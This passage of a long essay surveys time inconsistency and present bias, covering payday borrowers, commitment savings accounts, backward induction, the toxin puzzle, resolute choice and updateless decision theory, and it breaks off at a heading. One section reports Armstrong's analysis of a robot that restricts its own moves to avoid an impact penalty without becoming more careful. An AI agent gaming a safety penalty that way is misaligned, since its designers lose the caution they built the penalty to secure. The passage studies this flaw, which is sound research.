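Researchers usually call a person sophisticated if she correctly predicts what she will do. The student fits this definition because he predicts he will stay for 6 hours and does. An observer who assumed that the student knew how much fun parties are would conclude that he has no present bias. In general, as a naive agent settles into its false belief, the observer's estimate of β rises until it equals β̂. Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication" and argue that it accounts for the payday estimates, since 0.86 is closer to the 0.92 that new borrowers believed than to their true 0.73. The fit is only rough, and they acknowledge that nobody has explicitly tested for apparent sophistication.

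Changing the agent's incentives is more revealing. Suppose the student gets a job with early starts, so that each hour at a party now makes the next day worse by 6 units. He believes that parties are worth 10 units an hour and that he gives the next day full weight, so he predicts that he will cut down to 4 hours. On the night, though, he counts the harm as only 3 units an hour and stays for 5 hours. He explains the extra hour by raising his estimate of what parties are worth again, this time to 12, and ends up back at 6 hours. Someone who did get 10 units an hour from parties and had no present bias would have cut down to 4 hours and stuck to it. Like the student, the experienced borrowers overestimated how much they would respond to a change in incentives, in their case a reward for borrowing less.

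The student's naivety should also show when the setting changes, because he has learned only about parties. If he takes up dieting, he will start by overestimating his patience again. This could explain why the payday borrowers forecast accurately while subjects in the transcription experiment, where the work was unfamiliar, forecast poorly. Heidhues and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, whose subjects quickly got better at predicting how much work they would be willing to do. There is stronger evidence that these subjects learned how unpleasant the work was than that they learned about their own present bias.

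Adults have had decades to notice their present bias, yet they are still very naive about it in new situations. That is hard to explain if people learn general lessons about themselves. It seems to me the best argument for this explanation, though it doesn't show that misread memories are the cause.

### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

If people mispredict their own behaviour, their choices can mislead anyone trying to infer their preferences. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that an economist who saw only the gym contracts and assumed that members had forecast their attendance correctly would have wrongly concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week. Software that chooses what to show people makes similar inferences. The usual method assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors, and looks for the preferences under which their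 choices would be best.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example of someone mispredicting her own preferences. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which leads her past a donut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in, although another branch of the same chain was nearer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, and she reaches the café.

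The agents in their model discount hyperbolically, and each place to eat has one effect on arrival and another a step later. Suppose the steepness of the discounting, k, is 1. A donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, and the café is worth 4 and then 6. The nearer donut shop is 3 steps from the start, the one on the route to the café is 4 steps away, and the café is 6. At the start, Alice values them at 0.90, 0.67 and 1.32, so she heads for the café. One step from the donut shop on her route, she values the donut at 2.33 and the café at 2.20.

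Alice is naive because she evaluates her later choices using the delays as they look from the start. Beth resets the delay to zero when she predicts each later choice, so she knows that the short route ends in a donut. An 8-step route that avoids the shop is worth 1.04 to her, more than either donut. Without such a route, she would go straight to the nearer branch.

Suppose a system observing Alice assumes that she predicts her own behavior accurately. It would then infer that she knew from the start she would end up eating a donut, yet walked past a chance to get the same donut sooner. The system can attribute this to random error or conclude that she particularly likes the second branch. If it concludes that she likes the branch, it has mistaken her lapse for a preference, and it will recommend the donut shop to her even though she set out for the café.

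Evans and colleagues avoid this by inferring the agent's self-model along with its preferences. They describe each possible agent by its preferences, its beliefs about which places are open, its discount rate, how randomly it acts, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Their program calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed path, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into probabilities for the different kinds of agent. In Alice's case, the program infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

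The method can infer that a person prefers the option she chooses less often. In one example, an agent goes to the donut shop twice and takes Beth's longer route to the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café trip as an error.

Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what such an agent really wanted, so they compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth. In the second, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They more often supposed that Alice hadn't known about the nearer shop, or liked the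 second one better, and the program's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. The third used the example with two donut trips and one café trip. Of 50 people, 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split.

Human judgement may be a reasonable standard for the program's inferences. Heidhues and colleagues cite a study by Fedyk in which the average subject understood other people's present bias almost perfectly but was completely naive about his own. Still, agreement with human judges shows only that the program reasons as people do about a simple case, and people can misjudge what a stranger wants for lunch.

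More observations of the same kind don't always reveal what someone wants. The student who overrates parties stays for 6 hours on an average night, but so does a person with no present bias who really gets 10 units of fun an hour, and a person who gets 6 and ignores the next day completely. Asking people to predict how long they'll stay doesn't distinguish the student from the person with no present bias, because both correctly predict 6 hours. Evans and colleagues allow their agents to be wrong about which shops are open, but not about how much they enjoy what the shops sell. An observer who likewise assumed that the student knew how much he enjoys parties would put the fun at 8 units an hour, when it is really 6, even if the observer knew that the student's β was 0.5.

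## Does an accurate forecast protect the agent?

An agent with an accurate self-model is never surprised when its preferences change, but knowing its β does not change the value of β. Its later selves will still do things it would now rather they didn't, and it can only plan around them or give something up to restrain them.

An agent that accurately forecasts its future preferences can plan around them using Strotz's consistent planning, which works backwards from the last day. Game theorists call this backward induction. They treat the agent on each day as a separate self that chooses only for that day. Each self does what is best by its own preferences, given what the later selves will actually do.

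### Paying for a lock

In the ticket example, a sophisticated agent refuses the trader's reversible swap and so saves both fees. But it still doesn't get the ticket worth 15, which it wants on day 0.

Suppose the trader offers a swap that nobody can undo. The agent will pay up to 2.5 for it on day 0. A trader without competitors can charge nearly all of that, which leaves the agent hardly better off by its day 0 preferences. The agent still does well by its long-run preferences, with β set to 1, because it pays at most 2.5 to turn 10 into 15. A naive agent would pay just as much for the swap, but nothing extra to make it irreversible.

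The lock has to be binding. On day 1 the agent will prefer the 10 and would pay up to 2.5 to get out of the lock. If the trader can still release the agent, the agent can predict on day 0 that he will sell it the release, so it won't pay for the lock.

### A task that gets harder every day

A sophisticated agent can sometimes do well without a commitment device. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has a task that takes 10 units of effort on day 0. The effort required rises by 20 percent a day, and the agent must do the task by day 10, when it takes 61.9 units. Doing the task on day 0 is best by the agent's long-run preferences.

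A naive agent compares doing the task today with doing it tomorrow. Tomorrow's cost is 1.2 times today's, but the agent gives it only half weight, so waiting seems to cost 0.6 times as much as acting now. The agent waits, expecting to do the task tomorrow. The comparison has the same result every day, so the agent doesn't do the task until day 10, at a cost of 61.9. *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, a 2014 paper by Kleinberg and Oren, gives a similar example of a package that should be sent right away but isn't sent until the end of the period.

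The sophisticated agent starts from day 10 and works backwards. On each earlier day, it compares the cost of acting that day with half the cost on the first later day when it would actually act.

| Day | Cost of acting | How waiting looks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.9 | not possible | acts |
| 9 | 51.6 | 31.0 | waits |
| 8 | 43.0 | 31.0 | waits |
| 7 | 35.8 | 31.0 | waits |
| 6 | 29.9 | 31.0 | acts |
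| 5 | 24.9 | 14.9 | waits |
| 4 | 20.7 | 14.9 | waits |
| 3 | 17.3 | 14.9 | waits |
| 2 | 14.4 | 14.9 | acts |
| 1 | 12.0 | 7.2 | waits |
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | waits |

Since the agent would act on day 6, its earlier selves must treat day 6, not day 10, as the deadline. By the same reasoning, its selves on days 0 and 1 must treat day 2 as the deadline. The agent therefore does the task on day 2 at a cost of 14.4, even though it knew from the start exactly what the two-day delay would cost.

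A fairly small error removes most of this protection. An agent that believes its β is 0.57 makes the same predictions as the sophisticated agent and also pays 14.4. An agent that believes its β is 0.6 predicts that it would act on days 1, 4 and 7. On each of those days, waiting three more days looks cheaper, so it ends up paying 61.9, like the naive agent. An agent that is too pessimistic does better than any of these. If it believes its β is 0.4, it expects that a task left undone today will stay undone until day 4, when it will cost 20.7. Half of that is more than the 10 it would pay today, so it does the task immediately.

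### How bad can it get?

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, worked out the worst case over all tasks of this general kind. They draw a task as a network of situations, joined by steps that each have a cost, and the agent must get from the start to the goal. Instead of discounting later costs by β, they multiply present costs by b. The two are equivalent when b is 1/β, so in the example b is 2. In situation u, the sophisticated agent moves to whichever situation v minimises

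b × c(u, v) + C(v)

where c(u, v) is the cost of the step and C(v) is what its later selves will really pay from v onwards.

A sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible total. The proof works backward from the goal. Suppose the limit holds in every situation the agent could move to next. If the agent took the first step of the lowest-cost route, it would count that step at b times its cost, and its later selves would incur at most b times the lowest cost of the rest. The agent therefore perceives this option as costing at most b times the lowest total. It chooses the option with the lowest perceived cost, and the true cost is never higher than the perceived cost, so the limit holds for the current situation too. In the example, the limit is 20 and the agent's total cost is 14.4.

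For a naive agent, the ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the cost of the task nearly doubled each day, the naive agent would still wait, and after ten days its cost would be about 1,000 times the original, compared with at most twice the original for the sophisticated agent. Kleinberg and colleagues show that agents who underestimate their bias can also suffer exponential losses, while an agent who overestimates it, believing b to be some larger b′, incurs at most b′ times the minimum cost.

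These limits describe the worst task for each type of agent, and on some tasks the naive agent does better than the sophisticated one. Suppose both give future work half the weight of today's work. Each can do 10 units of work today and finish the job with 1 more tomorrow. If the agent puts off the last part until the day after, that part takes 1.9 units. If it leaves the whole job until tomorrow, the job takes 21.8. The naive agent expects to finish tomorrow, so it counts starting now as 10.5 units and waiting as 10.9. It starts, puts off the last part, and does 11.9 units in total. The sophisticated agent foresees that delay and counts starting now as 10.95, so it waits and does 21.8 units.

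Foresight does more harm when the agent is choosing when to enjoy something. If the same numbers are pleasures, the agent can have 10 units on day 0, 12 on day 1, and so on up to 61.9 on day 10. The naive agent waits as long as half of 61.9 is more than it can have now, so it stops on day 7 and gets 35.8. The sophisticated agent correctly predicts that on day 9 it would take the 51.6 rather than wait. Because of that, it would take the 43.0 on day 8, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so it takes the 10 on day 0. In pleasure-seeking tasks, a naive agent gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share of it.

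A commitment device can fix this. If the agent could rule out days 7, 8 and 9 in advance, then on day 6 it would compare 29.9 with half of 61.9 and wait. It would also wait on every earlier day, and so get the full 61.9. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that deleting even a small fixed share of the options in a network, if they are well chosen, can reduce the worst shortfall from exponential in the network's size to a power of that size.

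Offering a bigger reward is less dependable. In one of their examples, where b is again 2, the first part of a job costs 3, and the second costs 3 if the agent does it straight away or 5 if it puts it off. The agent gets the reward only on finishing. A reward of 9 is just enough to get it to start, because it knows that it would abandon the job if it put off the second part, and so it won't put it off. With a reward of 10, it would put off the second part and still finish, but the extra cost makes the job not worth starting. A reward of 11 is enough to make the job worth starting despite the delay.

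### Do people choose the right lock?

Some people do accept restrictions on their future choices that bring them no other benefit. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account that paid the same interest as an ordinary one but blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target the client had chosen, except in emergencies such as a hospital bill. Of those clients, 202 (28 percent) opened one.

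After a year, clients who received the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about 80 percent of what they had started with. A third group got a visit encouraging them to save, but no offer of a lock. Clients with the offer increased their savings by an average of 288 pesos more than this group, which could have been chance, although they were also 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. The encouragement may therefore account for part of the gain. Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit. Of the 62 clients who had locked their money until they reached a target amount, only 6 had reached it.

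John (2018) tested a stricter account with another Philippine bank in *When Commitment Fails*. Clients committed to regular deposits and chose their own penalty for falling behind. Of those offered the account, 27 percent signed up, and average savings rose by 429 pesos compared with a control group. Another group was offered an account that only restricted withdrawals. In that group, 42 percent accepted, but average savings rose only about a third as much. However, 55 percent of the clients with the stricter account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account.

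John's explanation is that clients set penalties too low because they underestimated their present bias. In the ticket example, suppose the agent can't lock the 10 away but can set a fine on day 0 for taking it. On day 1 it will value the 15 at 7.5, so the fine must be at least 2.5. If the agent believes its β to be 0.6, it expects to value the 15 at 9 and sets a fine of 1. It then takes the 10 anyway and pays the fine. If it believes its β to be 0.51, it sets a fine of 2.35, still takes the 10, and loses more. A completely naive agent sees no need for a fine, so it takes the 10 without paying one.

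A large fine is risky in John's model because the agent may lose its income, be unable to save, and owe the fine despite having enough self-control. A sophisticated agent that needs a large fine may therefore prefer no commitment. The survey answers fit this account. Clients who seemed more aware of their time inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Ordinary bad luck explains the defaults less well, since most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan. John treats weak penalties as one possible explanation and also considers others, such as overoptimism about income and persuasion by the bank's marketers.

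High failure rates are common in such trials. In one trial from John's comparison of earlier work, 11 percent of smokers agreed to stake their savings on a nicotine test, and only 34 percent of those who agreed passed. Smokers who failed weren't necessarily worse off, because they may have cut down while trying to pass. The exception was a trial of Indian data-entry workers. About a third of them chose contracts that halved their pay if they missed a daily target, and they met their targets 97 percent of the time. Branch and Mosenkis (2022), in *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, suggest that the workers used the contracts to hold themselves to a minimum output rather than to achieve more.

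Signing up for a commitment may not show that a person foresees a problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym-goers some contracts that committed them to go more often and others that committed them to go less often. Many accepted the first kind, and about half of those people also accepted the second. It is hard to see how one accurate forecast could justify accepting both. Ashraf and co-authors had found that women whose survey answers showed a preference reversal were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, although this result was only marginally significant and there was no clear effect for men. Among the gym-goers, however, accepting a contract had little connection with being time-inconsistent or believing oneself to be.

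Making people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the gym contracts, as John's account would predict if the contracts were too weak for many of these people. The contracts increased exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them left people worse off overall, and that a plain subsidy for each visit would have produced the same increase more efficiently.

### When there is no last day to start from

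Consistent planning can give even a perfectly accurate agent an arbitrary answer. In the delay example, moving the deadline from day 10 to day 11 makes the sophisticated agent act on day 3 instead of day 2, and moving it to day 12 makes the agent act on day 0. Without a deadline, backward induction has no last day to start from. The agent could then expect to act every fourth day, starting on day 0, 1, 2 or 3. All four patterns are self-consistent, because no self gains by departing from the pattern if it expects later selves to keep to it. But the agent pays 10 under one pattern and 17.3 under another.

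Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which agents avoid the problem altogether. They dropped Strotz's assumption that an agent gives the same weight to a given delay at every age. In their setting, an agent at time k gives the weight d(k, t) to a reward at time t. It is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

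d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

So the agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down together as it ages, but their ratios must stay the same. If a ratio changes, the agent will reverse its choice between some pair of rewards. On day 0, the agent with β = 0.5 weights days 1 and 2 equally, but on day 1 it gives day 2 only half the weight of day 1. It reverses its choice between 10 on day 1 and 15 on day 2 because the ratio of 10 to 15 lies between a half and one.

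Exponential discounting isn't the only time-consistent kind. An agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, is also time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of an inconsistent agent, which always cares about only the present step and the next one. It can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step for 2/3, then take 2/3 or wait another step for 3/4, and so on. If it doesn't realise that its preferences will shift, it waits forever and gets nothing. Smaller shifts do less damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss by the first self's standard is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next, plus a negligible amount for the far future, so rounding errors in an agent's discount rate, for example, can't ruin it.

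If the two-step agent knows its preferences will shift, it has two consistent plans: taking the reward at odd steps or at even steps. The first self prefers the 2/3 at step 2 and, because it moves first, can wait for it. But Lattimore and Hutter leave open how successive selves should settle on one plan in general, and they count this as a reason to build agents with time-consistent discounting.

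They prove that an agent that knows all its future weights always has at least one consistent plan, provided it has finitely many possible actions and observations and the far future counts for vanishingly little. They cut the problem off at later and later dates, solve each version by backward induction, and show that some of these solutions converge on a plan for the endless problem.

Without the condition about the far future, a consistent plan may not exist, however well the agent knows itself. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort on whatever day the agent does it and brings 30 units of enjoyment afterwards. There is no deadline, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Doing the chore now is worth 5 to the agent, never doing it is worth 0, and leaving it to any later self, however distant, is worth 10. Today's self should therefore do the chore only if no later self would. But if no later self would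 do it, the next self is in the same position and should do it too, which is a contradiction. A plan in which no self ever does the chore also fails, because today's self would then do better by doing it. If δ is even slightly below 1, a consistent plan does exist, because a long enough wait is no longer attractive.

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a LessWrong post, describes cases where a consistent plan exists but is bad. A character named Dean stays up late working because he doesn't believe his future selves would work hard even if he went to bed early. In the post's formal example, every self correctly predicts what later selves will do, and all the selves want the same thing, but they still do badly.

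A simple case has the same structure. An agent with no present bias and a δ of 0.9 can take 2 units, 1 unit or nothing each day. Each self expects later selves to take 1 unit a day as long as every earlier self has done so, and to take nothing ever again once any self has taken a different amount. Taking 1 unit a day forever is worth 10 in total, while taking 2 units today and nothing afterwards is worth only 2. So the agent takes 1 unit a day forever, and all its predictions about its own behaviour come true.

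The threat is the weak point because, if one self did take 2 units, the next would do better to take 2 as well than to punish everyone by taking nothing. Lattimore and Hutter's results rule out such plans for time-consistent agents. If no self would gain by departing from the plan in any situation, including after an earlier departure, the plan is as good as the best one. According to the LessWrong post, the threats may not be credible, but an agent might carry them out if distrust were part of its identity. A present-biased agent needs no such threats. The agent that took 10 units of pleasure on day 0 correctly predicted that its later selves would not wait.

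### A robot that restricts its own moves

Some AI safety researchers have proposed subtracting an impact penalty from an AI agent's reward so that the agent avoids large side effects. In a version called attainable utility preservation, the penalty depends on how much each step changes the agent's ability to achieve some other goal, compared with doing nothing at that step. This reference point is called a stepwise inaction baseline because it resets at every step.

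Stuart Armstrong showed in a blog post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, that the penalty can give a robot a reason to restrict itself. The robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on its ability to reach a red button, which it doesn't want to do. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and brings the robot from 7 squares away from the red button to 3. If reaching the red button is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9, its value rises from 0.48 to 0.73 along the way, and the robot incurs a total penalty of 0.25 for the increase. A detour of 46 steps keeps it further from the red button but delays its reward.

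Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. It incurs a single penalty for this, then can walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because being closer to the red button no longer makes that button easier to reach. In Armstrong's example, this scores better than either route. The robot would therefore give up some reward to restrict its later choices, which is his test for time inconsistency.

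Odysseus had himself tied up because he would otherwise have steered towards the Sirens. The robot, by contrast, would never have gone south, and it can predict this correctly. It still blocks the move because the penalty depends on what it could do. The designers wanted the penalty to make the robot more careful, but after blocking the move, it takes the same direct route it would have taken without the penalty.

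The robot has the same incentive when the penalty compares its position with a fixed starting state, so the problem does not depend on the stepwise baseline changing at every step. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) traced the problem to how the penalty measures ability, by calculating the best the robot could do with the actions open to it. A penalty that ignored the robot's available actions would be an ordinary reward function, and the robot would have no reason to remove any of them. Armstrong added that the robot could count as time-consistent and still restrict itself just as effectively, by keeping all its actions but putting itself in a state where the command to go south does nothing.

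## Can an agent keep to a plan that its later self will not want?

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent whose preferences will shift may be able to make a plan and carry it out without restricting its later choices. In the ticket example, this resolute agent turns down the 10 on day 1 and waits for the 15 on day 2. Unlike the naive agent, it pays the trader no fees. It also avoids the sophisticated agent's choice between settling for the 10 and paying to put it out of reach.

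As *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains, McClennen wanted a plan that the agent could defend both when making it and when acting on it, because coordination saves resources that the agent values at both times. He did not think that the later self should simply obey. Suppose the sophisticated agent can buy a lock by giving up 2 units of enjoyment on day 3. On day 0, it values the 15 minus this 2 at 6.5 and planning to take the 10 at only 5, so it buys the lock. Its prospects are still worth 6.5 on day 1. The resolute agent waits for the same 15 without giving up any enjoyment, so its prospects are worth 7.5 on both days, and both of its selves do better than they would under the lock.

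On day 1, however, the resolute agent could also take the 10, which it now values at 10. The main objection to resolute choice is that the agent's preferences on day 1 give it no reason to wait. It has already saved the price of the lock and will keep that saving whether or not it waits.

McClennen replied by rejecting separability, the assumption that an agent should choose on day 1 as if it had no past. An agent that always chooses that way will foresee doing so and buy the lock, which leaves both selves with 6.5. That is a good reason to want to be a resolute agent, but it is less clearly a reason for the day 1 self to wait, since that self is already free of the lock.

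*Connections* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from McClennen's book, describes resolute choice more narrowly, as his solution for agents who do not rank gambles by expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values). Such agents can abandon their plans even if their tastes do not change, so a defence of resolute choice for them does not automatically extend to present bias.

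### A million dollars for an intention

The objection is easiest to test where the agent's preferences never change. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if a reliable brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would arrive by 10 a.m., before you are due to drink, and you would keep it even if you didn't drink. The contract rules out hypnosis, forgetting the relevant facts, and outside incentives such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

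You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do. You also can't plan to form the intention now and drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe.

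In this case an accurate self-model costs you a million dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people might have a superstitious fear of a jinx if they took the money and then didn't drink. Someone with that fear could be confident that she would drink, and so could intend to. If the fear wore off by lunchtime, she would have won the money through a false forecast, without getting ill.

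*So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* names McClennen and David Gauthier as the most prominent dissenters from the view that an ordinary agent can't win the million-dollar prize. Both hold that a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns, even if this requires an act that does not itself serve them best. Someone who reconsiders in the afternoon never wins the prize, so McClennen and Gauthier conclude that it is rational to plan to drink the toxin and then to drink it.

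Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes Gauthier's test for such commitments. Under this test, you should keep a commitment if you expect that keeping it will make your life go better than if you had never made any commitment. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But if the money is not in your account in the morning, drinking would leave you worse off than if you had never committed yourself, so you need not drink.

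Gauthier's test supports drinking the toxin more clearly than it supports waiting for the 15. Without a commitment, the agent would have taken the 10 on day 1. By its day 1 preferences, the 10 is worth more than the 15, so the commitment has made its life go worse and the agent may drop the commitment. The commitment passes the test only if the agent judges by its day 0 preferences, or with β set to 1, and Gauthier's wording doesn't specify which preferences to use.

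Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises the connection Gauthier and McClennen draw between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. He rejects both Gauthier's argument from self-interest and the argument that an intention works like a promise to oneself. The million is a reason to have the intention, but by the afternoon it gives you no reason to drink. Philosophers who find it absurd to drink the toxin at that point count Gauthier's and McClennen's conclusion against the theories that led to it.

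### Regret, resolutions and precedents

Michael Bratman holds that an agent should keep to a plan unless there is some problem with it, and should consider how it will view its choice once the plan is finished. On day 3, when both tickets are in the past, an agent that took the 10 will presumably wish it had waited for the 15. But an agent that has banked the million and poured away the toxin will have nothing to regret. The prospect of regret therefore supports waiting for the 15 but not drinking the toxin, so Bratman's agent gets the 15 but not the million.

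Bratman's approach also covers a case where many small choices add up to a disaster. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking, yet the highest settings are excruciating. Bratman's agent would choose a stopping point and keep to it, because it would regret the result of continuing to move up.

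Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the man doesn't need a plan. He only needs to stop early enough, and at some point he may pass up a step that looks best then. Their reply wouldn't help the ticket-holder, who has only one chance to wait.

It isn't obvious why the agent's regret on day 3 should outweigh its preference on day 1. Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided. In later work he has moved away from the idea that a rational agent acts against its current preferences, and suggests instead that the agent may be under rational pressure to change them.

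The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), focuses on whether the agent reconsiders its plan. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention that a person forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. Temptation often changes her judgement as well as her desires, so if she reconsiders, she may sincerely conclude that she should give in. She can rationally avoid this by not reconsidering. On this account, the agent on day 1 never compares 10 with 7.5, so it isn't choosing the smaller number over the larger.

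The agent must still notice when something relevant has changed. If the 15 units come from a concert and the band cancels, the agent should reconsider, but an agent that keeps checking for such reasons has already begun to reconsider. A resolution would win you the million only if you knew at midnight that you would not reconsider it at any point the next afternoon, even with the vial in front of you.

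The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that the agent's present preferences can support the plan, because people resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent. If I give in today, I should expect to give in next time too. Suppose the ticket-holder will face the same choice twice more in later weeks. On day 1, taking the earlier ticket every time is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 to it, while waiting every time is worth 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5. It would take the 10 if it considered today's choice alone, but it prefers to wait if today's choice settles all three.

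The agent will still give in if it believes it can make an exception just this once, because taking the 10 today and waiting on both later occasions would be worth 25. Ainslie's account works if a lapse would make later lapses more likely, for example by destroying the agent's confidence in itself. If a lapse is only a sign of what the agent was going to do anyway, it is less clear whether the agent should give it so much weight.

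### Is a ruinous series of choices irrational?

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes an agent that ends up badly off even though its preferences never change and it makes no mistake about itself. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within an hour. God will expel her from Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces.

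Whatever else Eve does, taking one more piece gives her more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she takes every piece, and God expels her. A plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help if she can revise it, because the next piece is still worth taking.

Arntzenius and his co-authors accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones. They say that being unable to bind herself is not a failure of rationality. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each advising Eve on one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others say, so he should advise her to take piece 37.

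If he thinks the others reason as he does, as he might, refusing his piece would make him more confident that they will refuse theirs. An evidential decision theorist, who values an act partly for what it indicates, would treat this as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues would not, because they are causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about. They would also have to deny that Ainslie's precedents give someone a reason to resist temptation wherever a lapse only indicates later lapses and doesn't cause them.

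*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to money pumps even though their preferences have no obvious defect. If neither binding nor any other proposed solution works, being vulnerable to money pumps can't by itself prove that an agent's preferences are irrational.

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) reaches the same conclusion for ordinary finite cases. He holds that an agent's options are only the decisions it can make now. A series of acts spread over time is not an option, so it can't be what the agent ought to do, and a bad series doesn't show that the preferences behind it are irrational. In an example he adapts from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, editors invite a professor to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, and accepting but not writing it would be worst. The professor expects to procrastinate,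 so he ought to decline.

Hedden still leaves room to criticise the professor. If weakness of will is irrational, then so is the professor's inability to control his later self. And if the professor has no good evidence that he would procrastinate, his belief that he would is irrational, even though declining is the right decision given that belief.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to excusing a theory of choice on the grounds that the people it harms couldn't bind themselves. Eve with a lock faces a different problem from Eve without one, so the excuse amounts to saying that she would have been fine in a different situation. The excuse would be fair if no rule could have kept her in Eden without a lock, but Meacham shows that some rules could.

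He also distinguishes having a lock from having willpower. A lock gives Eve an extra option, which standard decision theory allows her to take. Willpower wouldn't help her if she follows that theory, because the theory requires her to abandon her plan at piece one million and one. A resolute agent therefore needs a different standard of rational choice as well as a strong will.

### Choosing one policy for every situation

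Meacham's own example of such a standard is "cohesive" decision theory. The agent considers complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision it might ever face, and scores each strategy S by the formula

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over every way w that the world could turn out. The term ic(w : S) is the probability the agent initially gave to w, supposing it follows S, and iu(w) is the value it initially gave to w. The agent then does whatever the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for its current situation. It can still respond to what it learns, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, but it doesn't use what it learns to rescore the strategies. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, is based on much the same idea.

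A resolute agent keeps a plan that it has made. An updateless agent needs no earlier plan, because it asks which policy would have been best to adopt at the start. Suppose you come across two transparent boxes. The first contains $1 million only if a very reliable predictor predicted that you would take just that box, and you can see that the money is there. The second always contains $1,000. A resolute agent that had never heard of the game has no plan to keep, so it may as well take both boxes. An updateless agent that judges policies by the outcomes they are evidence for takes only the first, because agents with that policy usually find $1 million in it. Meacham lists this among the counterintuitive results of his rule.

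An updateless agent is protected from its own present bias only if it keeps serving the values it began with. The formula's score uses the agent's initial values, so if the ticket-holder came into existence on day 0, it will wait for the 15. Meacham offers a second version that uses the agent's current values. This also protects Eve, whose values never change, but it would have the ticket-holder take the 10 on day 1.

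Both versions can also make an agent disregard an accurate forecast. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. Under standard decision theory, she should stay home. Under the cohesive rule, she should go, because the best complete strategy is to go and not drink. She would then go even though, unlike a naive drinker, she expects to drink once she is there.

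An agent that overestimates its resolve runs a similar risk. If the ticket-holder wrongly believes it will stick to its plan, it makes the same two swaps as the naive agent and loses both fees.

### Rewriting the preferences

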